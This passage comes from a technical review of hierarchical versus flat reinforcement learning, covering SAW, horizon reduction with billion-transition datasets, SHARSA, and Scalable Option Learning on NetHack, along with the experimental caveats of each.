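exp(αA(s, a, g)) log π(a | s, g) − exp(βA(s, w, g)) · KL( π(· | s, g) ‖ π_sub(· | s, w) )

The first term imitates recorded actions that bring the agent closer to the goal g. In the second term, w is a state that the recorded agent reached k steps later, and A(s, w, g) = V(w, g) − V(s, g) is the progress from reaching it. KL measures how much two policies differ, so π learns to do for the distant goal what π_sub would do for a good subgoal. With β = 3, a subgoal that raises the value by 1 counts about 20 times as much as one that leaves it unchanged. For distant goals, single actions hardly differ in value, so the second term provides most of the guidance.

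SAW doesn't need a network to generate subgoals at any stage, which seems to matter for complex bodies. In the giant humanoid maze, HIQL learned nothing useful when its manager had to output full states. Compressing the subgoals made the manager's task feasible, but SAW did worse when its short-range policy used the same compressed subgoals.

In the ant mazes, hierarchy helped because it trained agents on nearby subgoals, and a single flat policy could keep that advantage. The case for hierarchy during training still holds, but a manager looks unnecessary at deployment for these tasks.

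SAW scored 72% on the one-cube task after Zhou and Kao changed two settings, one of them in the value learner. With the usual value setting, it scored 32%. The other methods kept the same value-learning settings across all datasets. In the giant ant maze with images, value learning diverged for both HIQL and SAW, and a flat method that doesn't use one-step updates did far better than either. Recordings of a slow agent can also limit SAW. If the recorded agent takes 25 steps to reach places that a good worker could reach in 10, all the sampled subgoals are closer than they need to be.

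### From a million transitions to a billion

A flat agent might just need more data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using datasets of 1 million to 1 billion transitions, the largest about 1,000 times the usual size. (Park is also the first author of HIQL.) They chose four very hard tasks: arranging eight cubes, two versions of a button puzzle in which each press also changes neighbouring buttons, and the giant humanoid maze. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact positions instead of images and included only the relevant facts in each goal.

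The researchers first trained four standard flat methods, one of which only imitated the data. None solved all four tasks even with a billion transitions, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100%. The researchers also tried nine kinds of fix on SAC+BC, the flat method that did best on easier versions of the cube and puzzle tasks. These included networks with up to 591 million parameters and five times as much training. Some helped on individual tasks, but none worked on all of them. Poor data coverage is an unlikely explanation, because the same methods generally scaled well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, using data produced by the same scripts.

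Park and colleagues blame the length of the horizon. A one-step update copies part of its target from another estimate, including that estimate's error, so errors add up along the route. If every update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, one-step updates would accumulate an error of about 41 over a route of 4,096 steps. Updates that each span 64 steps would accumulate an error of only 0.64, because the route would need just 64 of them.

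One experiment used a lock with a chain of 256 to 4,096 states and two buttons. The correct button moves the agent forward, while the wrong one sends it back to the start. The data covered every state and button, so the agents didn't need to explore. As the chain grew, an agent with one-step updates got worse faster than one with 64-step updates. Both agents fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step agent's values were much further from the true ones, especially far from the goal. A bigger network or a lower learning rate hardly helped.

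The data suited the longer updates because each 64-step stretch contained either only correct presses or only wrong ones. Multi-step updates assume that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

On the four hard tasks, they separated two uses of a shorter horizon, in the value updates and in the policy:

| Method | Multi-step value updates | Two-level policy |
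|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | No | No |
| n-step SAC+BC | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical imitation | Learns no values | Yes |
| HIQL | No | Yes |
| SHARSA | Yes | Yes |

Adding 25- or 50-step updates to the flat agent, with the same network, substantially improved its results on many of the tasks. Zhou and Kao put the longest routes in the giant humanoid maze at about 3,000 steps, which 60 successive 50-step updates can cover. The improvement agrees with the online ant experiments of Nachum and colleagues, where a flat agent with multi-step returns got most of the same benefit. The claim that shorter horizons help value learning is therefore the best supported here, but shortening them doesn't require a manager.

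Comparing flat and hierarchical imitation isolates the effect of the policy, because neither agent learns values or explores. The two-level version still did much better on some tasks, including the one with eight cubes, where flat policies struggled to score above zero. The researchers argue that the right action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment, while the right action for a nearby subgoal is much simpler to learn.

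SHARSA, the researchers' own method, combines both reductions. A manager that imitates the data proposes 32 possible subgoals, and the agent picks the one with the highest value. A worker that also imitates the data then pursues it. The value of subgoal w moves towards

r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n−1} + γⁿV(s_{t+n}, g)

where w is the state that the recorded agent reached after n steps. Choosing from a list avoids having to adjust subgoals gradually, which makes little sense when part of the state is a button that is either on or off. Replacing this choice with gradient-based training made results worse, most of all on the puzzles.

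Only SHARSA and a variant that also picks the best of 32 actions achieved non-trivial success on all four tasks. SHARSA still didn't master them all, and more data sometimes failed to improve it. Each result comes from only four seeds.

It is still unclear whether hard manipulation tasks need a manager at deployment. Zhou and Kao's results suggest that a flat policy can learn what the hierarchy learned, but SAW scored only 4% with three cubes, and neither paper tests it with eight. Training SAW on the billion-transition dataset would be the most informative next experiment.

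### Thirty billion frames of new experience

Plentiful data can also come from a fast simulator, where the agent does explore. Until recently, hierarchical agents were too slow to benefit. Parallel copies of an environment may run different options with different rewards, which makes them hard to process together. Henaff and colleagues solved this in Scalable Option Learning (SOL) by using one network for the manager and all the options. An extra input selects which policy the network represents, so a GPU can process all the copies in one batch.

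SOL ran 35 to 580 times as fast as four public implementations of hierarchical methods, including HIRO and option-critic. It ran at 86% of the speed of a flat agent. Training on 30 billion frames of NetHack took about two weeks on one processor, at roughly 25,000 frames per second. At one thirty-fifth of that speed, the same training would take about 16 months. SOL gains this speed by using samples freely, so it suits simulators much better than physical robots.

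In SOL, the manager chooses an option and how long to run it, from 1 to 128 steps. The designers supply a reward for each option by hand. In NetHack, one option earns reward for increasing the game score and the other for regaining health. SOL finished well ahead of the flat agents described in the previous section and was still improving when training ended. The same was true for three game characters. Without the option rewards, the hierarchical agent did no better than the flat ones, so extra data didn't make up for the missing rewards.

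Two smaller tasks show what the manager contributes. In ZombieHorde, the agent has to retreat from a fight and rest, often for dozens of steps, before it can destroy more zombies. The other agents levelled off at about five zombies, while SOL kept improving. In TreasureDash, the agent has 40 steps to earn 1 point for each piece of gold it collects and 20 for leaving by a staircase. It scores 20 if it only collects gold or only leaves, and at best 28 if it collects eight pieces and then leaves. SOL came close to 28 by running its gold option for exactly 16 steps and then switching to the stairs.

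Adding copies of useful options made little difference. Two irrelevant options slowed learning, although the agent eventually caught up. A designer with plenty of simulated data can therefore tolerate some bad guesses in the list of rewards, as long as it also contains the ones the task needs.

In some tasks, enough data removed the need for a hierarchy. Flat agents largely solved all the standard point mazes after enough training, so Henaff and colleagues designed the harder G-shaped maze described in the previous section. SOL's main tests provide good evidence about delayed rewards and local optima, but little about finding a first reward, because none of them has a single reward at the end.

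The comparison with flat agents also didn't control for discounting. In the code printed in the paper, SOL's manager applies its discount of 0.99 once per option, much as HIRO's does, whereas a flat agent applies it at every step. The flat agents' tuning covered the weights of the extra rewards but not the discount, so part of SOL's lead in ZombieHorde and NetHack may come from discounting distant rewards less. This can't explain its lead in TreasureDash, where the best plan is still worth about 20.7 to a flat agent after discounting, compared with 18.5 for going straight to the stairs.
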